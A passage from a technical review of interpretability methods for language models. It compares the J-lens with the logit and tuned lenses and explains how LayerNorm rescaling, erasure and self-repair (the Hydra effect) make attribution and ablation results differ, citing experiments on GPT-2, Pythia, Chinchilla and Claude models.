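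The results were reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The J-lens was worst, and through most of the network its KL divergence from the output was even higher than the uncorrected logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues consider this acceptable because they didn't design the J-lens to predict the output. Its readings of intermediate words are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it can only show single-token words.

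They also tested whether the model uses the directions the lens identifies. Each token's direction is given by its row of $W_U J_l$. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, the J-lens showed "Soccer". They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions each hidden state contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

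This result is less surprising than it looks, because the J-lens is defined to select directions that influence which words the model says. In a more demanding experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for the same concepts without the lens, by taking the average hidden state for a request to talk about a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each direction into a combination of 16 J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange with each. It succeeded in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and in 5% with the remainder.

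The J-lens also outperformed the other lenses in intervention experiments. On prompts that need several steps of factual recall, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same word. Swapping two intermediate words redirected the answer more often when the swap used J-lens directions.

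Anthropic invited outside comments on this work. In the collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also written at Anthropic's request, accepts the central claims but predicts that the J-lens will be a limited tool, useful for tasks such as generating hypotheses about unusual model behaviour.

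### A failed replication on GPT-2

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports much worse results. Its author, a self-described beginner, reimplemented the method with AI help. In checks of the code, setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the directly measured effects of small changes to within about one part in a million.

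The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token, on 60 prompts that the fit had not used. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

This doesn't contradict the results on Claude models, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token. The post's second measure, which is closer to the method's purpose, compares the probabilities that the two lenses give to each of the five tokens after the next one. The J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it was worse by 5 to 7 nats, and the gap mostly grew with distance. But this measure still tests only the prediction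 of specific tokens in ordinary text. The post didn't test the main claims for the method, which are that the lens finds intermediate words and that swapping its directions changes answers.

The amount of data probably doesn't explain the failure. A fit on 150 sequences gave nearly the same result as the first fit on 30, and on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens beat the other lenses at finding intermediate words with as few as ten sequences. The choice of token positions made more difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Unusual states at the start of a sequence apparently distort the average in GPT-2, but leaving out early tokens brought no meaningful improvement on Sonnet 4.5.

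The post also shows that a ranking measure can easily mislead. The output step adds a constant to each token's logit, and in GPT-2 this constant correlates with how common the token is (r = 0.656). When the author subtracted it, the median rank at the first layer tested worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the apparent success of early readings therefore came from favouring common tokens. In another test, when the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top choice was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates.

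The post plausibly suggests that GPT-2 is an unusually easy case for the logit lens. As support, it cites a remark by Belrose and colleagues that some results "did not generalize" to other models, but that remark is about using lenses to edit toxic behaviour out of a model. When they compared the accuracy of the lenses, the tuned lens did better throughout.

### Comparisons on other open models

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. For prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they recorded the first layer at which the state's name entered each lens's top five at the position of the city. The median was layer 7 for the J-lens and layer 22 for the logit lens. No wrong state's name entered either lens's top five at that position, so the early readings were specific to the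 correct state. The J-lens had a much smaller advantage on questions that the model answers with written reasoning. When the answer was readable before the reasoning began, the J-lens showed it at most a layer or two earlier than the logit lens.

The directions of the two lenses also have different effects on the model. The logit lens's direction for a word is the one the output step uses to score that word, while the J-lens's direction is one that later layers usually turn into the word. Zahedi and colleagues tested both on prompts that name a country and ask for its capital. They first tried to make the model output a particular capital by adding that word's direction to the last hidden state of the prompt. This worked for at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 onward with the logit lens's direction, but only from layer 28 onward with the J-lens's. They then tried to replace the country at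 its own position, so that the model would compute the new capital itself. At layer 20, this succeeded for 73% of pairs with the J-lens's directions and 2% with the logit lens's. The two directions for the same word were almost perpendicular at layer 8 (a cosine of 0.06) and became similar only near the output.

The J-lens missed many ordinary words. When Zahedi and colleagues tried the same kind of replacement on antonyms and English–French translation, neither lens's directions worked for more than 7% of pairs. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the new word worked for 80–88%, so the state contained the necessary information. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower in the J-lens's readings at their own positions. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which keeps only the effects a word has in every context. A country's name has much the same effect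 everywhere, but the effect of "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, varies with context.

For some measurements, correcting the logit lens changes almost nothing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when reasoning models settle on an answer. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. The tuned lens gave the same result in at least 99.2% of cases for each of the four combinations of model and test they compared. The logit lens was therefore enough for this check, though a yes-or-no threshold hides differences in the rest of the distribution.

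Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and runs the model from there, so that its own layers decode the state. The two methods agreed on only 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In almost all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. The reverse happened on 0.0% of steps at middle depth and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure, which misses answers more often than it falsely detects them.

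Drift can't explain the disagreement at the final layer, where the logit lens gives exactly the model's own next-token probabilities. The state may contain the answer while the model is about to write something else. Or the model may work out the answer only after the insertion, since Patchscopes, like a learned map, adds computation of its own. An example from Li and colleagues fits the first explanation. While solving a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 in one step and stated in the next that the minimum was 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at the derivation step and 1.00 at the next.

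## How LayerNorm changes attributions and ablation results

Every lens in the previous section ends with the model's final normalisation, which divides a state by a scale computed from that state. Direct logit attribution and ablation also end with this step, but each takes the scale from somewhere else. Two methods can therefore give different results for a component even when removing it doesn't change the output of any later layer.

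### Three divisors

| Method | Vector it scores | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at layer $l$ | The intermediate state $h^{(l)}$ | $\sigma(h^{(l)})$, the scale of that state |
| Direct logit attribution | One component's output $c_i$ | $\sigma(h^{(L)})$, frozen at its value in the normal run |
| Ablation | The final state $h'$ of the altered run | $\sigma(h')$, recomputed |

Within a single reading, a larger divisor flattens the distribution. It can change the order of the tokens only because the model adds the constants $\tilde b_v$ after dividing. Suppose token $a$ scores 10 before the division and has a constant of 0, while token $b$ scores 0 and has a constant of 1.5. With a scale of 5, $a$ leads by 2 to 1.5. With a scale of 10, $b$ leads by 1.5 to 1. A model that uses RMSNorm and has no bias in its unembedding has no such constants, so the divisor cannot change the order.

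Comparing readings from two depths is less safe. If layer $l$ adds $c$ to the state, the lens reading for token $v$ changes by

$$z^{(l)}_v - z^{(l-1)}_v = \frac{\tilde u_v\cdot c}{\sigma_l} + \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_l}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{l-1}}\Big)\,\tilde u_v\cdot h^{(l-1)},$$

where $\sigma_l$ is short for $\sigma(h^{(l)})$. Only the term with $c$ describes what the layer wrote. The other term rescales everything that was already in the stream. In the toy model, the fall in T's reading from 2.0 to 1.6 at the last layer consists of +0.4 from the layer's own output and −0.8 from rescaling. Someone who subtracted the two readings would conclude that the layer argues against T, although it adds 2 to T's coordinate.

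The problem is common because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that found exponential growth. Dividing both states by the final scale avoids the rescaling term. In the toy model, this gives T a logit of 1.2 before the last layer and 1.6 after it, and the difference is exactly the layer's attribution. This method is useful for tracking contributions but poor for reading predictions, because early states are much shorter than the final one, so their logits all lie near zero and the distribution looks almost uniform.

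### Removing the last layer of the toy model

The toy model's last layer writes $(2,6,0,0)$. With the scale frozen at 5, its attribution is 0.4 to T and 1.2 to U. Removing the layer nevertheless raises T's logit, because the scale drops from 5 to 3. The size of the error from freezing the scale depends on the measure.

| Measure | Normal run | Layer removed, frozen scale | Layer removed, recomputed scale |
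|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of T | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Centred logit of T | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Logit of T minus logit of U | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Probability of T | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The frozen scale gets the direction wrong only for the raw logit. On the other three measures, removing the layer helps T in both calculations, because the layer supports U more strongly. But the frozen scale accounts for only half the change in the logit difference, about a third of the change in probability and a fifth of the change in the centred logit.

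### The rescaling formula

Rushing and Nanda derive a general formula for this effect. Let $h$ be the final state in the normal run, with scale $\sigma$, and $h'$ the final state after the ablation, with scale $\sigma'$. Let $z$ be the token's logit in the normal run without its constant, so $z = \tilde u_v\cdot h/\sigma$. The new logit is

$$z' = \frac{\tilde u_v\cdot h'}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(z + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\right), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\tilde u_v\cdot(h'-h)}{\sigma}.$$

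Here $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect, measured with the old scale. Subtracting $z$ gives

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

For T in the toy model, this is $(5/3-1)\times 1.6 + 5/3\times(-0.4) = 1.07-0.67 = 0.4$, as observed.

The formula assumes that only the final normalisation comes after the ablated component. Rushing and Nanda derive it for a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel, where this assumption holds. If later layers respond to the ablation, the formula still holds as long as $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ includes the changes in their outputs.

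Since the existing logit is usually larger than any one component's share of it, even a small change of scale can matter. Suppose we zero a component with attribution $D$ to a token whose logit is positive. The logit rises instead of falling if

$$\frac{D}{z} < 1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma},$$

that is, if the component supplied a smaller fraction of the logit than of the scale. The toy model's last layer supplies 25% of T's logit, but removing it shrinks the scale by 40%.

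The same formula holds for the difference between two tokens' logits. Rushing and Nanda consider a scale that shrinks slightly, with $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. If the two logits differ by 10, the rescaling alone adds 0.2 to the difference. This is not negligible, because in many models a head's direct effect counts as large when it exceeds 1, and it rarely reaches 4.

A component doesn't need to be very large to change the scale by this much. With a stream that has zero mean, the scale is proportional to the length of the state. If $g$ is everything in the final state except the component's output $c$, then

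$$\|g+c\|^2-\|g\|^2 = 2\,g\cdot c+\|c\|^2 .$$

Zeroing the component therefore shrinks the scale unless $c$ points against the rest of the stream strongly enough to make the right-hand side negative. If $c$ is perpendicular to $g$ and one fifth as long, the ratio of old to new scale is $\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 1.02.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with another vector of similar length, so its effect on the LayerNorm scale depends mainly on whether the original output was better aligned with the rest of the stream than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda expect that it usually was. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too, and their outputs partly point in the same direction. An output from an unrelated prompt is less likely to share that direction. Mean ablation should fall between zero ablation and resample ablation, because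 an average of many different outputs is usually shorter than the outputs themselves but not zero.

### How often the scale shrinks

Rushing and Nanda tested this on Pythia-160M with a million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset. They chose head 11.2, in the last layer, because it shows the effect well, and selected the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Ablating the head shrank the final scale on 90.66% of these tokens with resampling, 98.75% with the mean and 100% with zero. The algebra suggests this order. But the percentages don't measure how much the scale shrank, and the tokens were chosen to make alignment between components likely.

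The effect of zero ablation differs between heads. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the final state by around 5% and often raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer processes this head's output, so only the change in scale can be responsible. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two kinds of ablation did, while for another head in the same layer all three kinds had similar effects.

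A shrinking scale counts as a form of self-repair because it offsets part of the damage from an ablation. It helps the correct token only if that token's logit is positive, since dividing by a smaller scale makes a negative logit more negative. To estimate the scale's contribution, Rushing and Nanda started with the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the ablated head's direct effect. They then subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and assigned the remainder to the final normalisation. Changes in earlier normalisations count towards the heads and MLP layers that depend on them.

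Their introduction suggests that the scale may account for 30% of self-repair, but the number they measured is a share of the head's direct effect. For each selected token, they divided the repair due to the scale by the head's original direct effect and clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. The average over these tokens was around 30% in many layers of several models. If all mechanisms together made up for 60% of a head's direct effect, and the scale made up for 30%, the scale would account for half of the self-repair.

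The cut-offs also affect the number. If the scale more than made up for the head on three tokens out of ten and made the damage worse on the other seven, the result would still be 30%. Without the cut-offs, a few tokens with tiny direct effects dominate the average and make it uninterpretable. Rushing and Nanda therefore treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise estimate. The experiments do show that the final normalisation is too influential to ignore. This surprised Rushing and Nanda, who had expected attention heads and MLP layers to explain almost all self-repair.

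### The size of the error in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured how much a change in LayerNorm's scale alone makes attributions differ from the effects of ablation. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the head's attribution to the correct token with the direct effect of removing the head, which is the fall in that token's logit when the scale is recomputed. Direct effects exclude any response by later layers, so only the scale could make the two differ.

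On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49.07% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small with the same architecture had an error of 57.85%. Both figures are averages over all heads, including many that have little direct influence on the output, so they don't show how well attribution ranks the few heads with the largest contributions.

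The rescaling formula explains why the error can be so large. For a component with attribution $D$ and a recomputed effect $E$, again defined as the fall in the logit,

$$D-E = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)(z-D).$$

The error depends on how much the rest of the model contributes to the logit. A component with zero attribution can still have a considerable effect when LayerNorm is recomputed, if it changes the scale and the rest of the model contributes strongly to the token's logit. Accordingly, Baroni and colleagues found that the error was not a consistent proportion of the effect.

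The formula also shows why centring the logits matters. Suppose the average logit over the vocabulary is 30 and the correct token's is 40. If we ablate a component with no attribution to any token and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, the correct token's raw logit rises by 0.8. But the average rises by 0.6, which the softmax cancels, so only the remaining 0.2 affects the probabilities.

Rushing and Nanda centre all their logits for this reason. Baroni and colleagues define their error for the correct token's logit and don't mention centring in the definition, so their 49% may include shifts that have no effect on the prediction. When the last layer of the toy model is removed, the attribution error for T is 200% of the recomputed effect with raw logits, 80% with centred logits, and 50% with the difference between T and U. The choice of measure changes both the error and the effect it is divided by,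 so one can't correct the published figure without repeating the experiment. Centring would not necessarily make the discrepancy small, since the toy model's error is still 80% with centred logits.

### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

If LayerNorm's scale never changed, attribution and the recomputed direct effect would be identical. Baroni and colleagues made models with a fixed scale by replacing each LayerNorm's standard deviation with its average over many tokens. The rest of the normalisation then folds into the neighbouring weights.

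Replacing all the normalisations at once ruins the model. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim avoided this in GPT-2 small by replacing them one at a time. Each replacement made the loss jump, and he continued training until it recovered before making the next. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the normalisations before the MLP layers first, then those before attention, and then the final one. For the larger models, they also needed a training term that penalises differences in scale between tokens.

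The table gives the cross-entropy loss in nats per token on a filtered version of the Pile. The middle column shows a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
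| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 nats compared with the original models. Part of this increase comes from the fine-tuning itself, as the control shows. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control.

In the version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, the attribution error was 0.00%, as it had to be, so the result mainly confirms that the removal worked. Heimersheim noted in his post that only the final normalisation matters for this comparison. Removing the others simplifies the interactions between components, but attribution doesn't depend on them.

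An attribution that is exact in the model without LayerNorm may still be wrong for the original GPT-2, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Baroni and colleagues found clear internal differences between the two. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the state vector at the first position of a text grows from about 500 to about 3,600 in the early layers, far above the lengths at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Heimersheim expected the altered model to have many similarities with GPT-2 but not identical mechanisms, and recommended it mainly because it is easier to study.

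Removing LayerNorm can also cause rare but extreme losses. On the unfiltered Pile, the GPT-2 XL model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although their median losses were close. The difference came from three of the 10,000 test sequences, which contained characters or combinations of characters that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The loss on a single token reached 5 million. Such losses are possible because the model lacks a final normalisation, which would limit how large a logit can become by giving every state the same length before the gain.

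In the original paper, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models perform comparably without it after training. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better, since the largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters. In their conference slides, they list removing LayerNorm from larger models as an open question.

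*Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a way to build the removal into training from the start. Its layer normalises each token separately early in training and gradually turns into a fixed linear or affine map. A model trained this way has no original LayerNorm version to differ from, so attributions would be exact for the model people actually use.

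### Why attribution patching did not improve

LayerNorm was also the main suspect for errors in attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Attribution patching skips the rerun and multiplies the difference between an activation's values in a clean and a corrupted run by a gradient:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot\big(a(x_{\text{clean}})-a(x_{\text{corr}})\big),$$

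where $f$ is the measured output, such as a logit difference, and $a$ the activation. Two normal runs and one backward pass provide estimates for all components at once.

Normalisation can make gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect badly wrong. Just before the toy model's output step, the state $(6,0,0,0)$ gives T a logit of 2.0, and patching in $(0,6,0,0)$ lowers it to 0. Attribution patching predicts no change, because at the original state T already has the highest logit that normalisation allows, so the gradient of its logit is zero in every direction. For the difference between the logits of T and U, attribution patching predicts a fall of 2, but the true fall is 4.

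Baroni and colleagues therefore expected attribution patching to approximate activation patching more closely after LayerNorm was removed. They compared the two methods on 480 indirect object prompts, using the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, where the approximation is known to be poor. For each layer, they added up the errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so there was no meaningful gain.

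They suspect that other nonlinear operations, such as the softmax in attention and the MLP layers, cause most of the error. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, and it patches whole hidden states, which is a large change. It doesn't show whether LayerNorm matters more when researchers patch single heads. But it does show a difference between direct logit attribution and attribution patching. Direct logit attribution only has to approximate the final normalisation, so a fixed scale makes it exact, while attribution patching also has to approximate every later layer.

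### Confidence neurons

Some neurons influence the output almost entirely through the LayerNorm scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies them under the name entropy neurons, though other papers call them confidence neurons. They sit in the last MLP layer and write mostly to the unembedding's effective null space, the directions that add almost nothing to any token's score. Writing in these directions still makes the final state longer, so the normalisation divides all the scores by a larger number, which flattens the output distribution.

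In the toy model, coordinate 4 has this role because the unembedding doesn't use it. Suppose a neuron adds $(0,0,0,7.5)$ to the final state $(8,6,0,0)$.

| | Final state | Scale | Logits of T, U, V | Probabilities of T, U, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | (8, 6, 0, 7.5) | 6.25 | 1.28, 0.96, 0 | 0.50, 0.36, 0.14 |
| Neuron removed | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 5 | 1.60, 1.20, 0 | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 |

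The neuron's attribution to every token is exactly zero. An ablation with a frozen LayerNorm scale would also show no effect. Only an ablation that recomputes the scale shows that the neuron makes the model less confident.

The entropy of the whole distribution is a better measure for this kind of component than accuracy, token rank or a logit difference. The tokens are in the same order in both rows, so accuracy and token rank would not show the neuron's effect. The effect on a logit difference is proportional to the gap between the two tokens' logits, so it is zero when they are tied.

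In GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues found that the neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space also had the strongest effects through LayerNorm. They then found a similar group in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. As in the toy model, these neurons strongly affected the entropy of the output but had little effect on the ranking of tokens.

The models without LayerNorm allow a direct test of this explanation. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the version without LayerNorm. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model but not in the model without LayerNorm, which means that these neurons had acted through LayerNorm's scale. Unexpectedly, the effect was also much weaker in the control, which still had LayerNorm. Fine-tuning itself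 therefore changes how much a model relies on these neurons, for reasons that remain unclear.

In their summary of the work, Baroni and colleagues report that removing these neurons changed the entropy about ten times as much as the loss. They also found that the top three neurons in GPT-2 small make the model less confident, while the top three in GPT-2 XL have about a tenth of the strength and make the model more confident. The LayerNorm scale can produce either effect. A neuron that cancels part of what is already in the null space shortens the final state and so sharpens the distribution.

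The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Losing the confidence neurons may be part of the reason, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause. Another possible cause is that attention and MLP layers now receive input vectors of varying length, which may impair their contribution to calibration.

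### When to freeze the scale

Recomputing the scale is the right way to find what the model would output without a component, and it is necessary for finding components that act through the scale. But the recomputed effects don't generally add up to the logit. In the toy model, the embedding, component A and the last layer have attributions to T of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to the logit of 1.6. If we subtract each of their outputs from the final state in turn and recompute the scale, the logit falls by 0.19, falls by 0.49 and rises by 0.40, respectively. These effects add up to a net fall of only 0.28.

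Shrinking every component by the same small percentage leaves the normalised state unchanged, so the effects of these small reductions cancel. If there are many small components and each is removed separately, with the scale recomputed each time, the effects therefore add up to roughly zero, whatever the logit is. Saying that a head supplied 0.8 of a logit of 1.6 requires a frozen scale. Such a statement describes how the components added up to the logit in one run, without predicting what would happen in another.

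Freezing can also be useful during an ablation. Rushing and Nanda note that a change in the length of the residual stream may be an artefact of the replacement, in which case some of the apparent self-repair would reflect the intervention and reveal little about the model. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or freezing LayerNorm while ablating. A frozen scale removes this artefact, but it also removes any real effect that the component has through the scale, so ablating a confidence neuron would show no effect.

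When the result matters, one can calculate the effect with both the original LayerNorm scale and the scale recomputed after the ablation. For a direct effect, this takes almost no extra compute, because it only requires dividing the same altered state by a second number. The comparison is most informative with centred logits or a logit difference. If the two results agree, the scale is not important for that component and measure. If they differ, the gap is the contribution of the final normalisation, which can occur even if no attention head or MLP layer responded to the ablation.

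## How later layers respond to an ablation

An ablation can change what later attention heads and MLP layers write, as well as the normalisation scale. Rushing and Nanda measure all these reactions together as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta z$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

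If the ablated head supported the token and self-repair is negative, later components also support the token less, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The early layers of Chinchilla 7B, which affect the output almost entirely through later layers, are an extreme case. Losses and compensation can also cancel out, so the later layers may have changed even when self-repair is zero.

### Erasure and takeover

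McGrath and colleagues use two toy functions to show how a component can have a large direct effect and no total effect. A component writes $x = u$, where $u$ is the input, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

They look for functions $f$ that leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero. There are two simple solutions:

$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

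In the first case the later component always cancels $x$, while in the second it does nothing until $x$ is missing and then supplies the same value. McGrath and colleagues call only the second case self-repair, but Rushing and Nanda's self-repair measure covers both, so "takeover" is a clearer name for the second.

| Intervention | Output under erasure | Output under takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | u − u = 0 | u + 0 = u |
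| Set x to zero | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + u = u |
| Set x to zero, hold f at its normal value | 0 − u = −u | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Set f to zero | u + 0 = u | u + 0 = u |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, $x$ has an attribution of $u$, and removing it does not change the output. The attribution is misleading under erasure because the contribution of $x$ never reaches the output. Under takeover, $x$ supplies the entire output in the normal run, so the ablation is misleading.

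Holding $f$ at its normal value while removing $x$ makes the output fall by $u$ in both cases. This shows that $f$ was reacting to the loss of $x$, but it doesn't distinguish erasure from takeover. Removing $f$ alone does, because the output rises by $u$ under erasure and stays the same under takeover. Removing both components also distinguishes them, because it leaves the output unchanged under erasure but eliminates it under takeover.

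### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in Chinchilla 7B. They ablated each attention and MLP layer on their 1,209 factual prompts. After each ablation, they calculated the direct effect of every later layer on the original top token and subtracted its value in the normal run. The sum of these changes is the compensatory effect:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j\ \text{later}}\big(\mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{ablated}}-\mathrm{DE}_j\big).$$

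In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation.

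These reactions explain why attribution and ablation disagreed so often. A layer's attribution correlated poorly with the effect of ablating it, except in late layers. In the middle layers, however, the direct effect correlated strongly with the compensatory effect, most of all at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance.

The 92% of variance explained measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit it restored. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, compensation would explain 100% of the variance. The regression slope, which measures the amount restored, was below 1 at every layer after layer 13. McGrath and colleagues estimate that the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, recovered about 70% of the lost logit.

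The 92% also does not mainly reflect takeover. Changes in later attention layers mattered most when an early layer was ablated. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less.

Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, yet it shows the same backup behaviour as GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected that dropout caused them, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours redundancy. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components by itself, which would also favour redundancy.

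### Single heads on ordinary text

To test smaller ablations on more varied text, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and used text from the Pile instead of factual prompts. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect.

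Repair varies widely around these averages. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for selected heads in Pythia-410M, the same head showed almost no repair on some tokens and more than complete repair on others, where the ablation improved the prediction. For head 20.14, direct effects were often large but had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Removing single heads did not give cleaner results than removing whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had hoped it would.

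They also looked for the MLP neurons that cause the erasure. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the self-repair is $0.7x$.

In Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct prediction rose most. Usually, that neuron had opposed the correct token in the normal run and opposed it less after the ablation. Choosing the largest rise favours neurons that start out opposing the correct token, so the result doesn't show how common erasure is across the layer.

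A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. On over 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied across tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

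Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess and several heads can therefore perform the same task. The first head to do so may write a signal that the task is complete. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would perform the task instead. As supporting evidence, they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input, and the head then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. But they note that later layers don't seem to compensate when some basic heads are ablated, such as those that copy information from the previous token.

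Partial repair may not matter much to researchers who only want to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, and Rushing and Nanda expect them to stand out even if repair hides part of each effect. Ablation is less reliable for components of borderline importance, or for tasks where later layers repair the damage completely.

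### Attribution to output that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one head's output through GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers. They used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which measures how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$. With the head's output as $b$ and the residual stream as $a$, a ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present.

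For head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2), the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the next layer. It dropped to 0.12 after layer 2's attention. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output.

To test whether these heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the states used to compute these heads' value vectors, but left it in place for the rest of the model. The ratio after layer 2's attention was now 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on these heads reading head 0.2's output.

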